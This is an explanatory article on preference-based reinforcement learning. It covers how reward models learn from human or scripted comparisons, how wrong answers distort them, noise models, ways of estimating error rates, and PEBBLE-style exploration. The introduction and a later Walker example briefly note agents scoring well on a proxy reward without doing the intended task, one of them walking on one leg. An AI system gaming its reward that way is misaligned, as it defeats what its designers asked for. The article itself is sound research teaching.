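# Feedback efficiency and feedback quality in preference-based reinforcement learning

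## How an agent learns from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, when nobody can write a formula for the behaviour they want. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a formula so that the environment can return a numerical reward after every action, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. For a robot that should scramble an egg, it is unclear how to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and a rough substitute may let the robot score well without doing the job. But a person can watch two short clips of the robot and choose the better one, and preference-based methods construct the reward from many such judgements.

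The main constraint is the person's time. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can watch, so researchers have worked hard to reduce the number of judgements it needs. But people also make mistakes, and an agent that learns from a few hundred judgements has few others to offset a mistaken one. Anyone planning such a project has to decide how few judgements to collect, given the mistakes people are likely to make.

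### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form on which later work builds. It uses two neural networks. The policy chooses an action for each state of the environment, and the reward model gives each pair of state and action a number. Training goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records what happens.
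2. The program cuts short segments from the recordings and shows two of them to a teacher, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or declares the pair impossible to compare.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
4. The policy trains, by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to collect as much of the learned reward as possible. The agent then acts again, and its new behaviour supplies new segments.

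In the 2017 experiments, the segments lasted one to two seconds, and the hired teachers averaged three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons per task performed close to one trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training instead of throughout it, the reward model captured only part of the task, because the agent soon reached situations unlike those in the early segments. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

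### From answers to a reward

Call the two segments A and B. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the number that the reward model gives to the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at step $t$. Adding these numbers over all the steps of A gives its reward sum, $R_A$, and the same addition for B gives $R_B$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, turns the two sums into a probability that the teacher will prefer A:

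$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means "the teacher prefers A to B", and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to predict the winner in much the same way. If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction, so comparisons alone don't determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues set it by normalizing the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

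Training the reward model means making its predictions agree with the answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\, y_A \ln P(A \succ B) + y_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

The label $(y_A, y_B)$ records the teacher's answer: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The program leaves out pairs that the teacher could not compare. $P(B \succ A)$ is one minus $P(A \succ B)$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of $L$ over the stored comparisons.

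A comparison doesn't tell the reward model which moment of a segment was good. Each answer pushes the predicted reward up for every step in the chosen segment and down for every step in the other, all by the same amount. The model can only learn to distinguish good moments from bad ones through many comparisons in which they appear alongside different moments.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose that A is the better segment and that the reward model already assigns it a reward sum 3 higher than B's. The formula gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95.3%. If the teacher answers correctly, the loss is $-\ln 0.953$, or 0.049. If the teacher picks B by mistake, the loss is $-\ln 0.047$, or 3.049.

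The size of the correction depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the difference between the sums changes. For this loss, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the answer, which is 0.953 − 1 = −0.047 after the correct answer and 0.953 − 0 = 0.953 after the wrong one. The wrong answer therefore produces a correction about 20 times as large as the correct answer does, in the opposite direction.

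Giving more weight to unexpected answers is desirable when answers are reliable, because those answers are the most informative. But the loss gives an unexpected answer the same weight whether it corrects the model or is a mistake.

If one of ten comparisons at this same difference is wrong, the nine correct answers push the sums apart with a combined force of 0.43, and the wrong one pulls them together with a force of 0.95. The difference shrinks until the forces balance at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With plenty of comparisons, the harm is modest, because the better segment still comes out ahead, though by a smaller margin. When comparisons are few, the mistaken one may be the only one that covers some kind of behaviour. The reward model will then tend to fit it, and the policy will be trained on a reward that favours the worse behaviour.

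A difference of 3 is not unusual either. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method that needs fewer comparisons because it explores first and reuses old experience, kept each step's reward between −1 and 1 and used 50-step segments for its locomotion tasks. Two sums can then differ by as much as 100, and a difference of 3 averages only 0.06 per step. At a difference of 10, the wrong answer's gradient is more than 22,000 times the correct answer's. The ratio grows mostly because the correct answer's gradient shrinks to almost nothing, since the wrong answer's gradient can never exceed 1.

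Christiano and colleagues partially addressed this in the original method by assuming a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, because they reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the pair. In the example, this assumption lowers the predicted probability for A from 95.3% to 90.7% and the loss from a wrong answer from 3.05 to 2.38. It also halves the ratio of the gradients to about 10. For very large differences, the gradient from a wrong answer fades towards zero, whereas with the plain loss it would stay near 1. The loss that Lee and colleagues give for PEBBLE does not allow for random answers.

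### Old experience and a changing reward

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy in step 4, but the reward model changes after every round of comparisons, and some algorithms handle that better than others.

An on-policy algorithm learns only from what the agent does under its current policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known example, collects a batch of experience, updates the policy and discards the batch. An off-policy algorithm such as soft actor-critic (SAC) stores every transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Because SAC can use each transition in many updates, it needs less experience than on-policy algorithms.

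The stored reward causes the difficulty. SAC trains a further network, the Q-function, to estimate how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Its training target is the stored reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. If an early reward model gave a stride −0.4 and a later one, trained on more comparisons, gives the same stride +0.6, the buffer holds both rewards. The Q-function then settles on a value between them that fits neither reward model, and the policy learns from that value.

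These errors also add up over time. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proved in *RIME* that if the learned reward differs from the true reward by $\delta$ on average over the situations the policy encounters, the Q-function can be off by as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is a hundred times $\delta$. Their result is for a reward model trained on wrong answers, but errors from an out-of-date reward add up in the same way.

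Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing on-policy algorithms, which need more practice time. Lee and colleagues argue that the slower learning also makes poor use of the teacher's answers. To test this, they rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, with the same reward learning and the same way of choosing questions, and called it Preference PPO. It became the usual baseline in the papers of 2021, but its scores are not comparable from one paper to the next. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the Preference PPO agent also gets a period of free exploration before the first comparison, which the original method lacked. By 2024 the baselines had changed, and Cheng and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE and its successors.

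### The test tasks and the scripted teacher

Much of the evidence on learning from fewer comparisons comes from two collections of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite has locomotion tasks, with a two-legged walker that must walk, a "cheetah" that must run, and a quadruped. Researchers score these by return, the total true reward over an episode. The better methods reach 900 or more on the walker when every answer is correct. Meta-world has manipulation tasks, in which a robot arm presses a button, sweeps a ball into a hole or hammers a screw into a wall, from starting positions that vary at random. Researchers score these by success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the goal. Unlike success rate, return gives credit for partial progress, so the same flaw in a reward model can look mild on one scale and severe on the other.

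Manipulation also takes far more feedback than locomotion. In the PEBBLE experiments, the budgets were 400 to 1,400 comparisons for locomotion and 2,500 to 50,000 for manipulation. At the pace of the teachers in 2017, one person would need one to two hours to make 1,400 comparisons and 42 to 69 hours to make 50,000.

Since every method needs several runs on every task (often ten), researchers mostly replace the person with a scripted teacher, a short program that adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the one with the higher total. The agent learns about this reward only through the teacher's answers. A scripted teacher is fast, and it lets researchers score the trained agent against the true reward. They can also control how often the teacher errs, as Cheng and colleagues did by reversing each correct answer with a fixed probability ε, the error rate.

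A script that always answers correctly tends to overstate how well human feedback would work. When Christiano and colleagues compared the two on the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged "ant". There, human answers taught the agent more than the script did, apparently because people had been instructed to favour a robot that stood upright.

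### Efficiency, quality and robustness

Feedback quality is how closely the answers match the judgement they are meant to express. A researcher can measure it before training by checking a sample of answers against a reference. For a scripted teacher, the reference is the true reward. The right reference is less clear when people give the answers, as the ant example shows, because an answer that disagrees with the benchmark's reward may still express what the person was asked for.

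Feedback efficiency is how well the agent performs for a given number of comparisons. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues measure it by keeping the teacher fixed and varying the number of comparisons. Robustness is how little performance falls as the teacher's error rate rises, which they measure by varying the teacher and keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For both, they divide the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents perform equally well.

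A method can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Cheng and colleagues tested PEBBLE and MRN, a later method that builds on PEBBLE to use feedback more efficiently. They first used a teacher that made no errors, then one that made errors at five different rates. The last two columns of the table show results averaged over those five rates.

| Task (score) | PEBBLE, no errors | MRN, no errors | PEBBLE, with errors | MRN, with errors |
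|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Quadruped (return) | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Button Press (success) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Hammer (success) | 37% | 67% | 26% | 6% |

MRN leads or ties on all four tasks when the teacher's answers are all correct, but trails on all four when some are wrong. Choosing a method from the error-free results alone would therefore mean picking the one that performs worse when the teacher makes mistakes.

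The individual gaps are less certain than the overall pattern. The error-free figures come from five runs each, and on Hammer the standard deviation between runs was 40 points or more for both methods, so the 30-point lead there could be luck. The drop from the error-free columns to the others is also an unreliable measure of robustness, because Cheng and colleagues at least doubled the number of comparisons once the error rate reached 20%. With the same number of comparisons, the drop would probably have been steeper.

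## Measuring how often the comparisons are wrong

Cheng and colleagues set the error rates in their experiments themselves, but anyone who works with human teachers has to measure the rate. A single percentage may not be enough, because a mistake about two nearly identical segments can do less damage than a mistake about an obvious pair. Researchers have written scripted teachers that make several kinds of mistake, and those kinds are a useful guide to what to measure.

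### Scripted teachers with known faults

The B-Pref benchmark has six scripted teachers, all of them versions of one program. For each pair of segments, the program goes through four steps:

1. If neither segment's true reward sum reaches a threshold $\delta_{skip}$, discard the pair.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{equal}$, call a tie.
3. Otherwise, choose A with the probability given below.
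4. With probability ε, reverse the choice.

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A} + e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher sum. With β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and with infinite β it always picks the higher sum. The discount γ, which is unrelated to the agent's discount factor, gives later steps more weight than earlier ones when it is below 1. The Oracle teacher has infinite β, γ = 1, and every other setting at zero. Lee and colleagues made each of the other five teachers by changing one setting.

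| Teacher | Changed setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | β = 1 | Often picks the worse segment when the sums are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, whatever the pair |
| Skip | $\delta_{skip}$ > 0 | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{equal}$ > 0 | Calls a tie when the sums are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of each segment |

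Skip and Equal withhold some answers but never give a wrong one. Each uses a threshold equal to a tenth of the average reward that the current policy earns over one segment, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If an agent averages a reward of 500 over a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 over a 50-step segment, and the threshold is 2.5.

Mistake is the standard example of uniform noise. Stoc errs less often as the difference between the reward sums grows, from 48% of the time at a difference of 0.1 to 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. Its error rate also depends on the units of the reward, so the same teacher would make far fewer errors on a task with rewards ten times as large. Stoc's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model's loss assumes, so that loss is better suited to Stoc's errors than to the other two teachers'.

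The Myopic teacher puts 65% of the total weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment, so it errs when a segment starts well and ends badly. Repeating a query would not reveal these errors, because the teacher would give the same wrong answer each time.

### Errors that depend on the segments

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) generalises this idea by giving every pair its own probability $N(A, B)$ that the teacher reverses the correct answer. The noise is uniform if $N$ is the same for all pairs and feature-dependent if $N$ varies with the content of the segments.

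In their similarity noise, teachers confuse segments that look alike:

$$N(A, B) = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert A - B \rVert^2}\right)$$

The distance $\lVert A - B \rVert$ compares the two segments' states and actions step by step. The teacher errs 25% of the time at a distance of 2 and 1% of the time at a distance of 10. A second version compresses the segments with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, and measures the distance between the compressed versions.

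Feature-magnitude noise represents a teacher whom some conspicuous quantity misleads. For the locomotion tasks Li and colleagues used the torques at the robot's joints, since large torques can make a movement look unstable, and for manipulation they used the displacement of the robot's hand. If Δ is the average size of that quantity in A minus its average size in B, then

$$N(A, B) = \sigma\big(\ln(1 + |\Delta|)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

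(The paper prints "sin" in this formula but describes a sign function.) The error probability is 50% when Δ is zero, 80% when A's torques are larger by 3, and 20% when they are smaller by 3. Swapping the two segments turns 80% into 20%, although the general definition requires $N$ to be the same in either order. The error probability therefore averages 50% over both orders, so the rates of 10% to 40% in the experiments must depend on some further selection of pairs.

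Margin noise reverses the answers to the pairs whose segments are closest in predicted value, up to the chosen error rate. The program ranks pairs by the difference in total reward that the reward model predicts for their two segments, so the affected pairs change as the model learns. Human teachers don't see these predictions, so the method approximates the difficulty of choosing between segments of about equal merit.

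Hybrid noise combines the margin with one of the other two kinds. Each pair receives a score,

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_f + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{score}_u$$

where $\text{score}_f$ measures similarity or feature magnitude and $\text{score}_u$ measures the reward model's uncertainty. The highest-scoring pairs get the wrong answer. Li and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 for the similarity hybrids, but for the magnitude hybrid they tried several values and selected one for each task and error rate. This makes its results harder to compare with those of the other kinds.

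They also tested an adversarial version, which reverses an answer when the reward model already gives the wrong answer a higher probability. This version requires the correct answers, so it is a stress test rather than a model of any real teacher.

Some of these definitions do not match how people make mistakes. Someone who cannot tell two clips apart will guess and be wrong half the time. But margin noise makes the teacher wrong every time on the closest pairs, and similarity noise does the same on pairs with a distance below 1.

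### Error rates in people

Published measurements of human error on control tasks seem scarce, and the clearest ones are hard to interpret. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked human answers about Adroit, a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The answers contradicted the true reward in 60% of comparisons in the pen-human dataset and 55% in the pen-cloned dataset. Yang and colleagues treat this as label noise and say it limited their method's performance on the task.

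But carelessness alone can't explain a rate above 50%. Someone who judges some pairs correctly and guesses on the rest will be wrong at most half the time. To be wrong more often, people must notice a real difference between the segments and consistently prefer the one with the lower reward. They were probably judging something other than the benchmark's reward, such as how secure or natural the grip looked. If the goal is a natural grip, such answers are correct and the benchmark's reward is the wrong reference for checking them.

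Rates of 55% or 60% could also arise by chance, but this becomes less plausible as the number of comparisons grows. With 100 comparisons, 55% is one standard error above the 50% expected from chance, and 60% is two. With 1,000 comparisons, they are about three and six standard errors above it.

The agents' scores don't establish how reliable the human answers were. Yang and colleagues compare three methods on these tasks, taking one method's scores from its original paper. Two of the three scored between 70 and 89, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly wrong. However, these methods learn from a fixed set of recordings and tend to stay close to the behaviour in them, so they can do well even with a wrong reward. Yang and colleagues also reversed scripted answers at random on the quadruped tasks, and every method did badly as the share reversed approached 50%. This shows that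 random errors are harmful, but not that the human answers were random.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic, and a disagreement rate of about 25% between labellers. These figures come from research on language models, where people compare written answers, so they may not apply to clips of robots. If two labellers err independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 25% corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, as explained below.

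### Error rates in vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, can replace the human teacher. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on pairs of still images rather than clips. They first prompted each model to describe both images and any difference relevant to the goal. In a second prompt, they had it choose the image closer to the goal from that description alone. They dropped the pairs on which a model was unsure, so the error rates cover only the pairs on which it made a choice.

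Li and colleagues trained agents on two tasks. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and in Soccer, a robot arm must move a ball into a goal. Higher returns are better in both tasks, which for CartPole means closer to zero because its returns are negative. For comparison, they also trained agents on answers with uniform noise at each model's error rate.

| Task and model | Error rate | Return, model's answers | Return, uniform noise |
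|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the 7B model was wrong almost half the time, yet its agent did far better than one trained with uniform noise at the same rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model making most of its errors on near-identical images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and a pole leaning slightly right at almost the same angle.

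The training procedure makes this explanation plausible. Training on a wrong answer raises the predicted reward for one image and lowers it for the other. When the images are almost the same, the network gives them almost the same reward, so the two changes largely cancel. They do not cancel when one image shows an upright pole and the other a fallen one.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model guessed on every near-identical pair and was always right on the others. An error rate of 45.8% would then mean that about 92 pairs in 100 were near-identical. The model would get all 8 of the other, more informative pairs right, whereas a teacher with the same overall error rate that was equally likely to err on every pair would get only 4 or 5 of them right.

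The evidence is limited, though. Li and colleagues generally used five runs per result, but they ran the larger models with one random seed each and don't separately state the number for the 7B model. The Soccer results show how unreliable single runs can be. With uniform noise, the return was 362 at an error rate of 35.6% but only 3 at 29.6%. None of the Soccer agents solved the task. In CartPole, uniform noise gave a better return than the model's own errors at error rates of 7.0% and 0.8%, so the model's errors had the advantage only in the first row.

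Li and colleagues ran each of their tests with scripted teachers five times, and the results give firmer evidence that the error rate alone doesn't determine the harm. With PEBBLE and an error rate of 30%, the average return on Hammer was 437 under uniform noise and 1,214 under a hybrid of margin and autoencoder similarity noise, a large gap compared with the variation between runs. On Walker, uniform noise did less harm, with an average return of 535 compared with 196 under autoencoder similarity noise, but those runs varied so much that the gap could be due to chance. Feature-dependent errors are therefore not reliably milder than uniform ones, and they can be harder for denoising methods to find.

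### Estimating the error rate

The simplest method is to check a random sample of answers against a trusted reference, which in a real project would be the careful judgement of whoever decided what the agent should do. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, the estimate of ε is 20%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. The true rate probably lies between 12% and 28%. Halving the standard error would take 400 checks.

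Mistakes in the reference distort the estimate. If the reference is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the teacher, a teacher who is wrong 20% of the time will appear to be wrong 23% of the time. The sample should also include segments from different stages of training, because an agent that has learned to walk produces harder comparisons than one that keeps falling over.

Recording how far apart the two segments were is also useful, because the CartPole result suggests that 20 errors on near-ties are a smaller problem than 20 errors on obvious pairs. Splitting the pairs this way makes each error rate less precise, since it is estimated from fewer pairs. If 50 of the 100 pairs are clear-cut and the teacher gets 5 of those wrong, the error rate on clear pairs is 10%, give or take about 4 points.

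When no reference exists, two annotators can answer the same comparisons separately. Suppose that each errs with probability ε and that their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

Rearranging gives $2a - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2$, and therefore

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

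If the annotators agree on 73% of the pairs, the estimated error rate is $(1 - \sqrt{0.46})/2$, or about 16%. With 100 shared pairs, the standard error is about 3 points. The method becomes much less precise as the annotators approach guessing. At 52% agreement, the estimate is 40% with a standard error of more than 12 points.

The equation has a second solution, 84% in the first example. The formula omits it on the assumption that annotators are right more often than not. This assumption matters on Adroit. Two independent annotators who each contradicted the reward 60% of the time would agree on 52% of pairs, and the formula would put their error rate at 40%.

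Shared biases are a more common problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes labellers' mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do as one possible source. A labeller who overestimates the agent's skill may prefer a segment with a risky action, even though this agent would do better with the safe one. Two labellers who share this belief will agree on the wrong segment.

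Suppose that a shared belief misleads both annotators on 10% of pairs, and that each errs independently on 16% of the rest. Each annotator's true error rate is then 24%. But they agree on 76% of pairs, for which the formula gives an error rate of 14%. The estimate is too low because the shared errors raise the agreement rate.

Even without a shared belief, the formula underestimates the error rate when some pairs are harder than others. If both annotators are always right on half the pairs and err independently on 32% of the other half, their error rate is 16%, but the formula gives about 12%. An estimate from agreement is therefore probably a minimum, and checking a small set of comparisons can show how far off it is.

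### Why small sets are fragile

An error rate is an average, so the share of wrong answers in a small set of comparisons can be much higher. With uniform noise, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution. The table gives the probability that at least half the answers in one feedback session are wrong.

| Error rate | 10 comparisons | 50 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
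| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 15% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 10% | 3% |

At an error rate of 40%, there is a 37% chance that at least half the answers in a session of 10 are wrong. In a session of 100, the chance is about 3%. The B-Pref experiments with PEBBLE used sessions of 50 to 200 comparisons, so a session that is uninformative or misleading overall would be rare at most of these rates. Later sessions can also dilute a bad one, because the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. The first session has no earlier answers to offset its errors, and it shapes the behaviour from which the next segments come.

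Even in a large session, only a few comparisons may bear on each distinction the reward model has to learn, such as whether to lean forward or how high to lift a leg. If 100 comparisons divide evenly among ten distinctions, each rests on only 10 answers. At an error rate of 20%, there is a 28% chance that at least half the answers are wrong for at least one distinction, although the chance that at least half of all 100 are wrong is negligible.

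## Exploring before the first comparison

The first feedback session is the most vulnerable to wrong answers, and if the agent is untrained, correct answers are also least useful then. A policy with random weights sends near-random commands to the joints, so the simulated robot twitches and falls over, and any two clips of it look much the same. Some earlier researchers avoided this problem by giving the agent demonstrations of the task, but these are hard to obtain. PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, instead lets the agent explore on its own first, so the teacher has varied behaviour to compare from the start.

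### Why varied clips are worth more

How much this helps depends on the teacher. The Stoc teacher from the B-Pref benchmark, for example, errs mostly on close pairs. If either segment is equally likely to be the better one, an answer with error probability ε supplies

$$I = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of information about which one it is, and one full bit would settle the question. At a gap of 0.1 between the true reward sums, an answer from Stoc supplies 0.0018 bits. At a gap of 1 the figure is 0.16 bits, and at a gap of 3 it is 0.72. One answer about two clearly different clips is therefore worth roughly 400 answers about two near-identical ones.

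So exploration can improve feedback quality as well as feedback efficiency if the teacher errs mostly on close pairs. It can't lower the error rate of the Mistake teacher, which is the same for every pair. An error-free script has no errors to reduce, but varied clips still help by covering more kinds of behaviour. If every clip in the first session shows a robot lying on its back, the reward model gets no evidence about standing.

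### A reward for novelty

During exploration the agent needs something to pursue, and Lee and colleagues chose the entropy of the states it visits:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability density of the agent being in state $s$. Entropy is low when the agent keeps returning to a few states and high when it spreads its time over many.

Nobody can compute $p(s)$ directly for a robot whose state is a list of dozens of numbers, but distances between stored states give an estimate. Suppose that the buffer holds $N$ states of $q$ numbers each. Draw a ball around one of them, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour at distance $d$. The ball's volume is proportional to $d^q$ and it contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, so the density there is roughly proportional to $k/(N d^q)$. Taking the negative logarithm gives $q \log d$ plus a constant.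 Entropy therefore rises with the average of $\log d$, which suggests the reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$. A state at a distance of 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and a state at a distance of 0.5 earns −0.69. As the agent keeps visiting one region, its stored states crowd together, the distances shrink, and the region pays less.

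The exploration phase repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores each transition in the replay buffer.
2. The program finds the distance from the new state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the stored states, takes the logarithm, and divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation.
3. SAC trains the policy and the Q-function on these rewards.

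Exploration ends after 10,000 steps, and the teacher then answers the first comparisons. On the locomotion tasks, that is about ten episodes, or half the interval between two feedback sessions. Lee and colleagues include these steps in their learning curves, so exploration gives PEBBLE no uncounted training when it is compared with other methods.

Exploration requires no feedback from the teacher, but novel states are not always useful. The distance used to measure novelty gives every number in the state equal weight, whether or not it matters to the task. A robot arm could reach many new positions without ever touching the object it should move, and the first clips would be varied but not very instructive.

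### What exploration gains when the answers are correct

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped with an error-free scripted teacher and ten runs per result. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six manipulation tasks from Meta-world, though these tasks required many more comparisons.

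These results don't show how much exploration contributed, because PEBBLE also uses a different learning algorithm and a different rule for choosing questions. To find out, Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to Preference PPO. Performance improved on Quadruped and Walker, but they claim no improvement on Cheetah. Adding exploration on top of relabelling also improved PEBBLE's results on Quadruped.

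The Preference PPO test separates exploration from PEBBLE's other changes, but exploration can help in more than one way. It gives the teacher better questions and gives the agent a policy that already has some control over the body. A quadruped that can stay on its feet might learn to walk sooner even if the questions were no better. An experiment could separate these effects by taking the first questions from an explorer's clips but training a policy from scratch. PEBBLE has a further advantage over Preference PPO because it keeps the exploration transitions in its buffer and continues to learn from them, while Preference PPO discards old experience.

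Better first questions also have a limited effect on the outcome, because most comparisons come later. On Walker and Cheetah, the 1,400 comparisons were collected in sessions of 140, so the first session supplied a tenth of them. On Quadruped, each session had 70 comparisons, so the first supplied a twentieth. The remaining comparisons used behaviour that the learned reward had already shaped. These later comparisons are necessary, since Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected every comparison at the start.

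Lee and colleagues also taught some behaviours by giving the feedback themselves instead of using a script. A one-legged hopper learned to backflip from 50 comparisons. The 2017 experiments used 900, but the two figures don't come from a controlled experiment. Lee and colleagues found that a Walker agent trained on the benchmark's reward got the maximum score while using only one leg, and they trained it to walk on both with 200 human comparisons.

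Lee and colleagues did the teaching themselves and knew exactly what they wanted, but other teachers may be much less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues asked five students from unrelated fields to teach the hopper a backflip, nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward function written by experts.

### How the gains disappear at the handover

PEBBLE keeps the policy and the replay buffer when exploration ends, but resets the Q-function. There is some sense in this, because the old Q-function estimates how much novelty lies ahead and the teacher wants something else. Cheng and colleagues identified the reset as a weak point, particularly when some answers are wrong. The handover from exploration to learning the task goes as follows:

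1. The teacher answers the first session, and a reward model with random initial weights trains on those answers alone.
2. The program replaces the novelty rewards in the buffer with the reward model's outputs.
3. A new Q-function, also with random initial weights, trains on these rewards and on its own estimates of what follows.
4. SAC shifts the policy towards the actions that the Q-function values most.

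The last step does not protect what the policy learned while exploring. The Q-function's values are close to random at first, and later they reflect a reward model that may have fitted wrong answers. Updates based on either can undo useful behaviour. The clips for the second session then come from the damaged policy, so the teacher has poorer material to judge.

Many of the answers at this point can be wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments at a 30% error rate, each Walker session had 100 comparisons, so about 30 answers would be wrong. The reward model has only these answers to learn from until the next session.

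To show the effect, Cheng and colleagues let Walker and Quadruped agents explore for 20,000 steps, then trained them on comparisons with a 30% error rate. Performance dropped on both tasks when this training began. They show the drop in learning curves but don't report its size. The exploration phase was more than twice as long as the 9,000 steps they used on these tasks in their main experiments, so these agents may have had more performance to lose.

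The plot covers only the 30% error rate, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from wrong answers and how much from the reset. The reset probably causes some of it. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Uchendu and colleagues that an agent with an inherited policy and a randomly initialised Q-function quickly loses the inherited behaviour. An agent with a perfect teacher might therefore also get somewhat worse at the handover, but accurate answers would help it recover.

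### The warm start

Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model during exploration as well. Before any comparison exists, the model learns to predict the novelty reward. Its outputs must lie between −1 and 1, so the program first rescales the novelty reward to fit:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}} - \bar{r}}{3\sigma_r},\; -1+\eta,\; 1-\eta\right)$$

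Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the novelty rewards, and $\eta$ is a constant, $10^{-8}$. The clip function replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A novelty reward 1.5 standard deviations above the mean becomes 0.5, and anything more than three standard deviations above it becomes just under 1. The reward model then trains to minimise the squared difference between its output and this target.

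While the agent explores, its Q-function learns from the same rescaled reward. When the comparisons begin, the agent keeps its policy, Q-function and reward model. These are consistent with one another, though they still reflect novelty rather than the task. The first answers then adjust a reward model that already distinguishes between states, and the Q-function can adapt from its existing values. In the 30% test, agents with a warm start lost less at the handover and recovered faster.

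*PrefO2O* (2026) offers a parallel in a setting where an agent learns preferences on some tasks and transfers them to a new one. Removing the inherited reward model slowed early learning more than most of the other changes tested, because a reward model then had to be trained from scratch before it could guide the policy. The inherited model contains preferences from related tasks, which should be a better starting point than novelty.

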